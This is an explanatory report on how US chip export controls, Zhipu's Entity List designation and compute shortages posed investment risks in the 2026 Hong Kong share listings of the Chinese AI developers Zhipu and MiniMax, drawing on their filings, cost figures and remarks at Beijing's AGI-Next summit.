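# US chip export controls and compute shortages as investment risks in the Zhipu and MiniMax share listings

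## The two companies, their listings and the US rules on chips

Zhipu and MiniMax are Chinese developers of large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and can write, answer questions and produce computer code. In January 2026 they became the first large Chinese developers of such models to sell shares to the public, both on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Building and running the models takes specialised chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the most capable ones and need the US government's permission to sell them to China. Buyers of the shares therefore took on a risk that few software investors face, because US officials could affect how good the companies' models became and how many customers they could serve. Analysts and some of China's leading AI researchers warned of this around the time of the listings, but investors still applied for more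 shares than were on offer.

### Two businesses with different customers

Zhipu began in 2019 as a spin-off from Tsinghua University in Beijing. It does business abroad as Z.ai, and its models are called GLM. It listed on the Hong Kong exchange as Knowledge Atlas Technology and changed its name to Z.AI Co. in July 2026. In its pre-listing filing on HKEXnews, the exchange's site for company documents, Zhipu reported having more than 8,000 institutional customers by mid-2025, including private companies and public bodies. It cited an estimate by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan that it had 6.6% of China's market for large language models in 2024, ranking second among all sellers and first among those that had no older line of business.

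Zhipu earned 85% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 from "on-premise" contracts, under which it sets up a model on the customer's own machines. Customers in mainland China paid 88% of that on-premise revenue, and most of the rest came from Malaysia and Singapore. These contracts matter for chips because the customer, such as a bank, supplies the hardware.

MiniMax, based in Shanghai, sells mainly to consumers. Its Hailuo AI app turns written descriptions into video, and its Talkie app (Xingye in China) lets people converse with invented characters. MiniMax reported in its pre-listing filing that such apps brought in 71% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025. The rest came from developers and companies that pay to use its models. It averaged about 27.6 million monthly users over that period and had about 1.8 million paying customers. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives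 2025 revenue of US$79 million, 159% more than in 2024, with over 70% of it from outside China. MiniMax has to find the computing power for every video and conversation its apps produce, whereas Zhipu can often leave the hardware to its customers.

Both companies were small and spent far more than they earned. Zhipu spent RMB1.59 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, more than eight times its revenue of RMB191 million. According to the risk chapter it filed on HKEXnews, MiniMax spent US$180 million on research and development in the first nine months of that year, more than three times its revenue. Because neither could meet the exchange's ordinary financial tests for a listing, both listed under Chapter 18C of its rules, a route for specialist technology companies.

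Zhipu listed first, and its shares began trading on 8 January 2026. It offered just over 37 million shares at HK$116.20 each, according to TMTPost's *Chinese AI Firm Zhipu AI Launches HK$4.35 Billion Share Sale* (2025). The Star's *Startups go public in litmus test for Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the sale raised HK$4.35 billion, or US$558 million. The offer price valued the whole company at HK$51.8 billion, based on figures in Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025).

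MiniMax followed on 9 January at HK$165 a share, the top of its announced range. Caixin Global's *MiniMax Kicks Off $540 Million Hong Kong IPO Amid AI Gold Rush* (2026) valued the company at roughly HK$50.4 billion at that price, almost the same as Zhipu. MiniMax had planned to sell about 25.4 million new shares, which would have raised HK$4.2 billion. *MiniMax Group HK$4.8 billion IPO*, published later by the company's lawyers, Davis Polk, puts the gross proceeds at about HK$4.8 billion before the over-allotment option, which lets the banks sell extra shares when demand is strong. At HK$165 a share, that implies a sale of about 29 million shares, so MiniMax must have enlarged the offering by some 15%.

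Both companies planned to spend most of the proceeds on research. Zhipu set aside about 70% for developing general-purpose models. Liao (2025), in *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut*, reported that MiniMax planned to put around 90% into research and development. A large part of AI research spending goes on computing power, so the value of the proceeds depended partly on which chips the companies could buy or rent.

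### Compute, training and inference

Compute is the computing power used to build and run AI models, and it comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. These AI chips carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, which the models require. Nvidia's graphics processors, or GPUs, are the best-known examples. Huawei's Ascend line is the leading Chinese alternative.

Developers use AI chips for training, which produces a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer users. A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers called parameters. Zhipu's GLM-4.5, released in July 2025, has 355 billion. During training, the developer feeds text through the model, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the parameters to improve the prediction. Repeating this over trillions of words occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months.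 A given model is trained once, but inference takes additional compute for every request.

Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token of training text, and inference takes about two per parameter for each token the model handles. Inference has therefore used as much compute as training once the model has handled about three times as many tokens as it was trained on. Zhipu reported an average of 4.2 trillion tokens a day for November 2025. If a single model trained on 20 trillion tokens had handled all of that traffic, inference would have used as much compute as the training run in about two weeks.

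This calculation somewhat overstates how much compute inference needs relative to training, because it leaves out the experiments and abandoned runs that come before a successful model, as well as the ways engineers save compute when serving one. Developers can also reduce the compute needed for both. MiniMax was early to adopt mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each token, and says it saves a significant amount of compute. Even so, the calculation shows why a popular product can strain a company's chip supply as much as an ambitious research programme does.

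A developer with too few chips for training releases its next model late or makes it smaller than it would like. One with too few for inference must slow its service, ration it or turn customers away. Many chips can do either job, so a company that runs short has to choose between serving its current customers and training its next model.

### What Washington let Nvidia sell to China

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technology to certain countries or buyers. Most US export rules on AI chips are in the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and applies. Whether a chip can be exported depends on how powerful it is, where it is going and who will receive it.

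Before January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to ship advanced AI chips to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it refused them unless the applicant could justify an exception. The policy on one class of chip changed in the month of the listings. President Trump had announced on 8 December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could have Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but no longer Nvidia's best. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) set out the terms on 13 January, five days after Zhipu's first day of trading. People who bought in either share sale could therefore have known about Trump's promise but not its terms.

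The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. It moved license applications for the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its "total processing performance" is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it can fetch data from memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

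The performance score is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs roughly 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The B200, from Nvidia's next generation, scores around 36,000, which is still over the limit. The bandwidth limit mainly affects inference. To produce each new token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the calculations.

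Case-by-case review is a long way from free trade, and the conditions were heavy:

- The seller must certify that exports will not delay any order from an American customer or divert factory capacity from chips meant for the United States.
- Total exports of a chip to China and Macau, measured in processing performance, may not exceed half of what customers in the United States have received of the same chip.
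- An independent laboratory in the United States must test each shipment before it leaves.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the seller must give BIS a list of the intended remote users who are in China or have a Chinese parent company.

The testing requirement also gave the US government a way to collect money. The rule covers only exports from the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan has to enter the country before it can be sent to China. The law firm Baker McKenzie's briefing *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* links the easier review to a 25% tariff on such imports. Trump had said in December that the government would take a quarter of the revenue.

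It was less clear how the new rule applied to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to fit under earlier American limits. The rule extends case-by-case review to "less advanced chips" than the H200. The H20 belongs in that group on performance, but the rule does not name it. The H20 also fits two of the rule's conditions poorly. A chip must have been commercially available in the United States when the rule came out, and exports are capped at a share of American sales, which would be small or nil for a chip made for China.

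American permission did not guarantee Chinese purchases either. According to investingLive's *US eases Nvidia H200 export rules to China under strict conditions* (2026), Beijing had signalled that companies should buy the H200 only in "special circumstances". Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, noted that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had said China was "rejecting" the chip. The Star mentioned reports that Beijing was encouraging technology companies to use Chinese chips. These accounts are second-hand, but they agree, and Sacks's remark carries some weight because he belonged to the administration that had approved the sales. In the month of the listings, a Chinese developer that wanted H200s therefore needed both governments to allow the purchase and could not count on either.

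### Zhipu and the Entity List

The controls also restrict specific buyers through the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations that may not receive controlled items without a licence. An organisation can be listed if there is reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that it is involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. A committee of officials from the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, makes the decision. It can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so a single department can keep a company on the list.

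The committee added Zhipu to the Entity List a year before the share sale, in the last week of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), dated 15 January 2025, announced 11 additions from China. The legal notice in the Federal Register (2025) took effect the next day. The 11 are Zhipu, nine of its subsidiaries and a business working on lithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips. MiniMax is not among them.

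The government's stated reason was that the Zhipu companies advance China's "military modernization through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". The notice contains no example of military work by Zhipu and names no project or customer, so an outside reader cannot judge how strong the evidence was, although its strength made no practical difference to investors.

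The licence requirement covers every item subject to the Export Administration Regulations, including software, technology and ordinary hardware as well as the most advanced chips. It applies to exports from the United States, re-exports from other countries and transfers inside China. A Chinese distributor with a lawful stock of American processors therefore cannot pass them on to Zhipu without a licence. BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial, and Malay Mail (2025) described such licences as generally refused.

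Under the January 2026 rule on the H200, a Chinese developer outside the Entity List could hope to buy the chips under a licence, or to rent them from a Chinese cloud company that had one. Zhipu is on the list, so the rule excluded it from both. A seller has to confirm that no Entity List company is a party to the transaction and that none will get remote access to the chips. If the buyer is a cloud company, which rents out computing power, it may not even give an Entity List company remote access to an algorithm trained on them.

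The listing governs what others may supply to Zhipu, so it does not stop Americans from using Zhipu's models, and it does not in itself forbid anyone to hold the shares. It also does not cover goods outside US jurisdiction, which is one reason Chinese-made chips mattered so much to the company. Washington was trying to restrict that supply too. On the day it listed Zhipu, it also listed Sophgo, a Chinese company that had ordered a chip from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC that matched one inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, and it tightened the rules meant to keep such chips from reaching Huawei.

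In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company in which listed parties own 50% or more. It suspended the extension for a year in November, after negotiations with Beijing. At the time of the share sale, the restrictions therefore covered only the ten Zhipu companies named on the list, though the wider rule could return when the suspension ended.

### Renting chips abroad

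The controls left one large opening because Chinese developers could still rent advanced American chips from non-Chinese operators. The operator bought the chips and kept them in its own building, and the developer sent its data and instructions over the internet. The licence requirement applied to shipping the hardware, which never went to a Chinese company. A Chinese company could not easily buy the chips itself, even for its own data centre outside China, because the January 2026 rule kept the presumption of denial for exports to any business with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it planned to use the chips.

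The H200 rule's conditions on cloud customers show that BIS had remote use in mind when it wrote the rule. But those conditions applied to chips sent to China under the new licences, not to machines already in Malaysia or Japan. A Chinese developer could therefore train and run its models remotely on American chips that it could not import, including chips more powerful than the H200, until a Commerce Department rule restricted the practice from 19 November 2026.

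The supply of chips to those foreign data centres was also legally uncertain. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework but, according to Baker McKenzie, had still not formally done so a year after the framework was published. Operators outside China were therefore relying on the announcement when they bought chips.

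It was already normal for developers of this size to rent computing power. MiniMax attributed the growth in its operating expenses from 2022 to 2024 mainly to outside cloud services for training, and Zhipu listed its reliance on other companies for computing resources among its main risks. Neither could afford to build data centres on the scale of the largest American developers. Their access to compute depended on what their suppliers could obtain and were free to rent out, as well as on what they could lawfully buy themselves.

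## What the companies told investors about sanctions and computing costs

A company that sells shares to the public in Hong Kong must publish a prospectus, the legal document that describes its business, accounts and risks. Zhipu and MiniMax both warned investors that they relied on other companies for computing power, and both said that they did not depend on American technology in any important way. Neither estimated how much a chip shortage could cost. Their accounts are more useful on that point, because they show how much the companies spent, how little revenue they had by comparison, and how long the money from the share sales would last.

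### What a risk factor is for

A risk factor is a passage in a prospectus that describes something that could hurt the company or its share price. Hong Kong's listing rules require these passages. Directors may also have to compensate buyers who lose money because of an untrue statement in a prospectus, and a material omission counts as one. Because buyers will find it much harder to sue over a danger the company described, lawyers tend to include almost anything that might go wrong, however unlikely.

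The warnings are a poor guide to how likely or serious each danger is. MiniMax wrote at the start of its risk chapter that it was "not in a position to express a view on the likelihood" of the events it described. It warned that export controls could materially harm its business, but it used much the same words about earthquakes and epidemics, and about paying staff in shares, which cost it US$8.6 million in the first nine months of 2025.

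MiniMax did put a figure on its copyright risk, giving US$75 million as the worst case for damages in a lawsuit by Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery. The studios sued in September 2025, alleging that MiniMax's Hailuo AI video service copied their characters. They listed about 500 registered works, and US law allows damages of up to US$150,000 for each work if the infringement was wilful. Losses from export controls can't be calculated with a similar formula, because they would depend on rules that the US government had not yet written, the chips that suppliers already held and the price of alternatives.

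Statements about what has already happened deserve more weight than warnings about what might happen, because directors are answerable if those statements are false. Zhipu and MiniMax both made some statements of the first kind about American technology.

### Zhipu's claim that the Entity List had not hurt it

Zhipu had been on the US Entity List for almost a year when it sold its shares. In its filing before the sale, it acknowledged that being on the list restricted its access to goods, software and technology covered by the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It said this had caused no material harm because it "did not rely on any EAR item" between the start of 2022 and June 2025. Its directors expected no material harm in the near future either, and its sanctions lawyers agreed.

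Zhipu had said something similar in January 2025, when the United States put it on a trade blacklist. It claimed then to have all the core technology it needed, according to Yicai's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*. The later statement is more credible because Zhipu gave a factual reason for it in a document for which its directors were legally responsible.

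Even if the claim was accurate, it covered less than an investor might have assumed, because it was only about the effect of the Entity List. Zhipu was already subject to the controls that applied to every company in China, and TechCentral (2025) noted the day after the announcement that these earlier bans limited its access to the most advanced chips. American controls as a whole could therefore have affected Zhipu greatly, even if its addition to the Entity List changed little.

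The regulations cover Nvidia's advanced chips, but a company that rents computing power from a Chinese cloud provider buys a service and never takes delivery of a chip. On that reading, Zhipu could truthfully say that it relied on no "EAR items" even if its suppliers ran Nvidia processors. Zhipu also bought some machines, however. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, which examines both prospectuses, found that sellers of computing hardware were among Zhipu's largest suppliers in 2022 and 2023. For the statement to hold for those machines too, either they fell outside the American rules or Zhipu judged that it did not depend on them.

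The directors also assumed in their forecast that Washington would not expand the restrictions or list more organisations. Investors worried about export controls feared exactly those changes, so they could take no reassurance from the forecast about new rules.

The summary of Zhipu's filing listed 12 major risks, none of them about US export controls. The closest was its reliance on other companies for computing resources, where Zhipu warned that interruptions or price changes could hurt its results. This was probably more useful than a warning about the controls themselves, because Zhipu could not readily import advanced American chips and the controls would affect it mainly through what its suppliers could offer and what they charged.

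By 2025 Zhipu was renting most of its compute. ChinaTalk found that Zhipu's five largest suppliers that year were all cloud companies, and that every cloud supplier it disclosed was Chinese. Zhipu, then listed as Knowledge Atlas Technology, reported in its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* that capital expenditure fell from RMB462 million in 2024 to RMB75 million in 2025. The figures do not establish the cause, because a fall that large is consistent with the Entity List making hardware hard to buy, but renting also saves cash upfront, and Zhipu was already renting heavily in 2024.

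Zhipu's largest supplier accounted for 13% of the company's purchases in the first half of 2025, down from 33% in 2022. Spreading its purchases this way would protect Zhipu if one supplier failed or raised its prices, but it would help much less if a new American rule cut off chips to Chinese cloud companies, because all of Zhipu's known cloud suppliers would be affected at once.

### MiniMax's suppliers and the controls on them

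MiniMax was not on the Entity List, but it depended on suppliers even more. ChinaTalk found that the company had no training clusters of its own and no meaningful computing capacity on its premises. MiniMax called this a "light-asset" strategy.

MiniMax's statement about American technology was similar to Zhipu's. The company said it had developed its products without directly using any material US software or technology, and without important components from US suppliers. It used some American service providers for its business abroad, but believed it could replace them at a similar quality and price, though it said switching might take time and disrupt the business.

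The word "directly" leaves out MiniMax's suppliers, the most important part of the supply chain. A few lines later, MiniMax warned that export controls could stop its technology suppliers in China from buying the hardware they needed to serve it, and that this could materially harm its operations. Even without buying from Nvidia, MiniMax could still depend on Nvidia's chips through the companies that rented computing power to it.

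As a recent example of how quickly chip supply could change, MiniMax cited the US government telling Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that it would need a licence to export the H20, its chip for the Chinese market. MiniMax still spent 30% more on research in the first nine months of 2025 than in the same period of 2024, although spending is an imperfect measure of compute because prices may also have risen.

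MiniMax's suppliers were less concentrated in China than Zhipu's. ChinaTalk identified five suppliers MiniMax had used that were Chinese, two that were based in Singapore and one that was incorporated in both countries. Suppliers outside China could lawfully buy chips that Chinese ones could not, so MiniMax may have had access to better hardware. Using them also exposed MiniMax to a different risk, because Washington could restrict the renting of American chips abroad.

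MiniMax's relationship with Alibaba added a commercial risk. Alibaba's cloud business supplied MiniMax with computing power, and an Alibaba subsidiary was a major investor before the listing. Alibaba also develops the Qwen models, which compete with MiniMax's. When chips are scarce, Alibaba has to decide how many to keep for Qwen and how many to rent to customers such as MiniMax. Its stake gives it a reason to keep MiniMax in business, but it earns only part of any profit MiniMax makes and all of Qwen's.

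MiniMax warned in general terms that a cloud provider could restrict its access or end a contract, which might interrupt its services while it looked for a replacement. If export controls caused the interruption, other Chinese providers would probably be short of chips too, making a replacement harder to find.

### How much of Zhipu's money went on compute

Zhipu spent RMB1,595 million on research and development in the first half of 2025, and over 70% of that, or at least RMB1,116 million, went on computing services. Its revenue in the same six months was RMB191 million, so it spent nearly six yuan on research compute for every yuan of revenue.

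Zhipu paid another RMB36 million for computing power for its commercial services, about 3% of what it spent on computing power for research. The amount was small partly because most customers ran the models on their own hardware. In the cloud business, where Zhipu supplied the computing power, costs slightly exceeded revenue of RMB29 million.

The six-to-one ratio of compute costs to revenue in the first half overstates the burden for the full year, because Zhipu earns most of its revenue in the second half. It reported revenue of RMB724 million for 2025, almost three-quarters of it from after June. Research spending was nearly the same in both halves and totalled RMB3,180 million. If compute again took 70% of that spending, it cost about three times revenue over the full year.

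The cloud business also improved, from a small gross loss in the first half of 2025 to a gross margin of 18.9% for the full year. Zhipu attributed the improvement on 2024 to more efficient inference, economies of scale and higher prices. But its overall gross margin fell from 56% in 2024 to 41% in 2025, partly because the lower-margin cloud business grew faster than the rest. As Zhipu sells more through the cloud, its profits depend more on what it pays for chips.

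The proceeds of Zhipu's share sale were modest beside these costs. Jiemian's *China's Zhipu AI debuts in Hong Kong* put the net proceeds at HK$4.17 billion, of which Zhipu set aside about HK$2.92 billion for research on general-purpose models (about RMB2.63 billion, at roughly RMB0.90 to the Hong Kong dollar). Research compute had cost at least RMB186 million a month in the first half of 2025. At that period's spending rates, the research allocation would have covered about 14 months of compute, or about ten months of all research spending, including salaries.

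At the end of October 2025, Zhipu had RMB8.94 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused bank facilities. This would have lasted around 27 months at the rate Zhipu was using money in the first half of the year, about RMB327 million a month. The net proceeds of the share sale would have added about 11 months. Zhipu went back to investors well before that money would have run out, seeking about US$4 billion in July 2026, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* (2026).

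These estimates assume that Zhipu could rent the chips it wanted at 2025 prices. If a shortage raised the price of compute by 50%, the HK$2.92 billion would pay for about nine months of research compute instead of 14. In the first half of 2025, the same increase would have added at least RMB558 million to Zhipu's costs, almost three times its revenue. Zhipu would have had to raise more money, reduce its research or charge customers more. More money would not have helped if suppliers had no more chips to rent.

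### MiniMax's costs and its larger reported loss

MiniMax spent US$180.3 million on research and development in the first nine months of 2025, a large part of it on cloud services for training. The total was 3.4 times revenue, so research compute cost no more than that. If cloud services made up the same 70% share as at Zhipu, they cost about US$126 million, or 2.4 times revenue.

MiniMax's share sale would also have covered its research costs for longer. The company had set aside about 90% of the proceeds for research, or about HK$4.3 billion (US$555 million) before the costs of the sale. Research had cost about US$20 million a month, so the money would have lasted almost 28 months at that rate.

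| | Zhipu, first half of 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | RMB191 million | US$53.4 million |
| Research and development | RMB1,595 million | US$180.3 million |
| Research as a multiple of revenue | 8.4 | 3.4 |
| Research spending per month | RMB266 million | US$20.0 million |
| Share sale money for research | HK$2.92 billion | About HK$4.3 billion, before costs |
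| Months of research it would cover | About 10 | Almost 28 |
| Reported net loss | RMB2,358 million | US$512.0 million |

The comparison somewhat favors MiniMax, because the Zhipu column covers only the weaker half of Zhipu's year. Over all of 2025, Zhipu spent 4.4 times its revenue on research. MiniMax also told investors that it expected both its research spending and its cost of sales, which includes the cost of serving users, to rise in 2026.

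MiniMax had little revenue per user to absorb higher cloud prices. Based on figures MiniMax reported, its companion app, Talkie, averaged about 20 million monthly users and brought in US$18.8 million over the nine months, or roughly ten US cents per user per month. Its Hailuo AI video service made about 34 cents per user, but generating a video usually takes far more computation than answering a message. Most users of both services paid nothing, so MiniMax had to cover the cost of serving them with revenue from advertising and paying users.

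The two companies' reported losses are a poor guide to what they spent on compute. Both had sold shares to earlier investors with special rights, including the right in some circumstances to make the company buy the shares back, so the shares count as debt under accounting rules. When the value of that debt rises, the company records a loss without spending any cash. Once the company lists, the special rights end and the debt becomes ordinary share capital.

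This effect was especially large at MiniMax. In 2024 it had operating expenses of US$290 million but reported a net loss of US$465 million, so at least US$175 million of the loss came from elsewhere, mostly from the rising value of these shares. In the first nine months of 2025 its net loss was US$512 million, US$208 million more than in the same period of 2024, while its research spending rose by only US$42 million. Treating that whole loss as money spent on running the business would greatly overstate how fast MiniMax was using up its cash.

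Operating costs mattered much more at Zhipu. Shares of this kind accounted for RMB429 million, or 18%, of its RMB2,358 million loss in the first half of 2025. Its adjusted loss, which excludes this item, share-based pay and listing costs, was RMB1,752 million. Most of that came from actual spending, the largest part of which was on research compute.

### Why Zhipu excluded American investors

Zhipu barred American investors from its January offering. It stated in its prospectus that it had not registered the shares under the US Securities Act and would sell them only outside the United States, to people who were neither US investors nor acting for one.

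The Securities Act requires a company to register shares before selling them or to use an exemption. Zhipu used only Regulation S, which covers sales outside the United States. Foreign companies often combine it with Rule 144A, which lets large institutions inside the country buy shares that the general public cannot.

Ordinary securities law therefore explains why Zhipu did not offer shares to the American public, but not why it turned away large institutions that could have bought under Rule 144A. The extra cost of preparing a sale under that rule might have deterred Zhipu, but it would not explain the ban on American investors abroad. Zhipu's restriction depended partly on who the buyer was, whereas Regulation S depends mainly on where the sale takes place.

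The US Treasury's outbound investment rules are a better explanation for the wider ban. They took effect on 2 January 2025 and limit American investment in Chinese companies that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI. For AI developers, the limits depend partly on what a model is for and how much computation its training took. An American investor generally has to notify the Treasury if training took more than 10^23 operations, and the rules generally prohibit the investment if it took more than 10^25.

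If a Chinese company is on the Entity List, these rules prohibit investments in it that would normally require only a notification. An American who bought shares in Zhipu's offering therefore risked breaking the law, whatever Securities Act exemption Zhipu had used.

MiniMax, by contrast, told investors that the US outbound investment rules probably applied to it, but that Americans buying its shares would probably only need to notify the Treasury, given the computing power it had used and the purposes of its models. Some investors had already told MiniMax that they intended to do so.

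Zhipu's next sale supports this explanation. In its July 2026 announcement on HKEXnews, the company offered new shares to large American institutions under Rule 144A. That exemption had also been available in January, and Zhipu was still on the Entity List. The relevant change was that Zhipu's shares now traded on an exchange. The outbound rules exempt certain publicly traded securities, and MiniMax had said this exception might cover its own shares after listing. Zhipu's January notice mentioned only securities law, so its reason remains an inference, but the outbound rules fit both decisions better.

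The exception may not last. MiniMax warned that the Trump administration had said in February 2025 that it would consider extending the limits to publicly traded shares. If it did, American funds might be unable to buy the companies' shares, which could lower the price and make it harder for the companies to raise money. Both were spending several times their revenue on research, so losing American investors could eventually reduce how much compute they could afford.

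## The warning that limited compute would hold Chinese developers back

Neither company told investors how much a chip shortage could cost it. On 10 January 2026, two days after Zhipu's shares began trading, some of the people who managed such shortages discussed them publicly at the AGI-Next summit in Beijing, which Tsinghua University and Zhipu hosted. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work. The speakers included Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, and Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had recently become Tencent's chief AI scientist, joined remotely.

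Tang, Lin and Yao held different views, though news reports tended to merge their remarks into a single warning that American chip controls were holding China back. Tang thought the gap with American models might be growing but did not attribute this to chips. Lin made most of the argument about compute. Yao agreed that compute was a bottleneck but still expected a Chinese company to lead the world.

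### Tang Jie on the gap with American models

In a speech about Zhipu's research, Tang warned that recent Chinese releases might lead people to think China had overtaken the United States, when in fact "our gap might still be widening" (translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). He was referring to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. He reasoned that most American models were still closed, meaning that their developers do not release the parameters. Chinese developers could therefore do very well among open models without having caught up with the best American ones.

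This explains why people might overrate China's progress, but it does not show that the gap was growing. Anyone who can use a closed model can still run the same tests on it and a Chinese model. But outsiders cannot see how its developer trained it or what stronger models remain unreleased, so the gap could be wider than public tests show. Tang gave no measurements in the translated speech, and he hedged his claim with "probably" and "might". Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) summarised his claim more mildly, as a view that the gap may not have narrowed.

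His opinion still deserves attention because he knew Zhipu's models well and had a financial reason to sound more confident in the week of the company's listing. Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) reported that others at the summit shared his concern. They considered the gap with the best closed American systems wide and thought it could grow.

Tang did talk about compute in the panel discussion, mainly to argue against relying on it. In Geopolitechs' transcript, he called brute-force scaling, which means adding ever more data and computing power, the "dumbest way" to raise the limits of models' intelligence. He said a developer could go from 10 terabytes of training data to 30 or 100, but had to ask whether the improvement was worth the extra one or two billion dollars. He proposed judging progress by "intelligence efficiency", the improvement a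 developer gets from each unit of resources.

He came closest to the compute argument in his closing remarks. Crediting Lin, he said that serving customers tied up compute, and he suggested that the government and other institutions could help reduce that burden. He accepted that there was a shortage but treated it as one of several obstacles to good research. He also still thought that scale mattered, since he had said in his speech that he would probably keep scaling in 2026.

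### Lin Junyang and Yao Shunyu on compute

The panel's moderator, Li Guangmi, asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin put the chance at 20% and called that optimistic. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* gave his estimate as less than 20%. Lin blamed the low odds partly on chips, but also mentioned America's head start and its investors' greater willingness to take risks.

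Lin estimated that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much compute as China. He was more concerned about how developers used it. He said OpenAI and its American rivals were putting huge amounts into research on the next generation of models, while Chinese developers used most of their compute for "delivery", or serving existing customers.

The two disadvantages multiply. Suppose an American developer has ten times as much compute as a Chinese one and uses half of it for research, while the Chinese developer can use only a fifth. The American developer then has 25 times as much compute for research. If it starts with 100 times as much in total, it has 250 times as much for research. The half and the fifth are invented, but the example shows why Lin cared so much about delivery.

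His range of 10 to 100 is closer to an impression than a measurement, and he did not say exactly what he was comparing. He could have meant Alibaba or Chinese developers in general when he said "we". The ratio between two companies could be very different from the ratio between all the AI chips in two countries.

Yao called it "highly likely" that a Chinese company would lead. He argued that once someone has shown that a method works, Chinese teams can reproduce it quickly and sometimes improve on it, as Chinese companies had done with electric cars. His example was pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. He said it was technically difficult, but Chinese teams were confident they could work out such methods within months of learning that they were possible. But he named OpenAI when asked which company would probably introduce the next fundamentally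 new approach.

Yao thought that China had to overcome a shortage of chipmaking capacity to lead, above all in lithography machines. *Dazzling Chinese AI debuts mask growing pains* (Wang, 2026), a report for the news agency AFP, noted that the American restrictions cover precision chipmaking equipment as well as the chips themselves. Yao also wanted better software for Chinese chips. Most AI programs were written for Nvidia's processors, so developers have to adapt them before they run well on anything else. He saw electricity and infrastructure as Chinese strengths.

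Yao gave even more weight to people's attitude to risk. He thought too few Chinese researchers were willing to spend years on unproven ideas such as long-term memory or continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its training ends. More chips would make such research easier to carry out, but would not be enough to make researchers willing to attempt it.

In Geopolitechs' transcript of the panel, neither Lin nor Yao mentions American export controls by name. They talk about compute and lithography, which The Decoder and other outlets connected to the controls. The connection is reasonable, because the controls restrict both the chips China can import and the machines it needs to make its own. But money also explains part of the difference in compute. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each spent tens of billions of dollars on data centres and other equipment in 2025, while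 Zhipu's share sale raised US$558 million. Even without the controls, Zhipu could have bought only a small fraction of what those companies did.

Tom's Hardware's *China's 1 billion AI IPO week highlights the limits of capital* argued that new capital could pay for engineers and rented data centres but could not create advanced GPUs or the fast memory they need. This argument is stronger for China as a whole than for any one developer, because even if the country has a fixed number of good chips, a company with more cash can outbid others for them. The listings could therefore give Zhipu and MiniMax more compute than other Chinese start-ups without helping China to catch up.

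The speakers may also have had a political motive. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) cited an analyst who suspected that they were lobbying Beijing to let companies buy Nvidia's H200, a chip that President Trump had agreed to sell to China a month earlier. Alibaba and Tencent would have gained from approval. Zhipu would have gained less because it could not lawfully receive the chips while it was on the Entity List, although it might have found Chinese chips easier to rent if larger companies switched to Nvidia's. None of the panellists mentions the H200 in the transcript, and Lin's description of the shortage could be accurate even if he was lobbying.

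### From fewer chips to lower revenue

For a shareholder, a shortage of chips matters if it reduces what the company earns. None of the speakers set out the whole argument, but put together in its strongest form it runs as follows:

1. Chinese developers have much less compute than American ones.
2. Serving customers uses most of it, so little remains for experiments.
3. With fewer experiments, they discover better methods later.
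4. Their products are therefore weaker.
5. Customers buy less or pay less, and revenue suffers.

Lin stated the first two steps directly, and Yao's remarks on chipmaking support the first. The second does not fit Zhipu's accounts. About 97% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2025 went on research, so its customers used very little, and its research was limited by how much compute it could find and pay for. Lin worked for a company with a large cloud business, whose "delivery" may have included renting chips to developers such as MiniMax.

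This could change as more customers used Zhipu's models over the internet. After the listing, Liu and Osawa's *China's AI Lab Zhipu Weighs Custom Chip* reported that surging demand and the export controls had made compute a growing constraint on Zhipu. Their account, which relied on three people with direct knowledge of the company's plans, is much closer to the problem Lin described.

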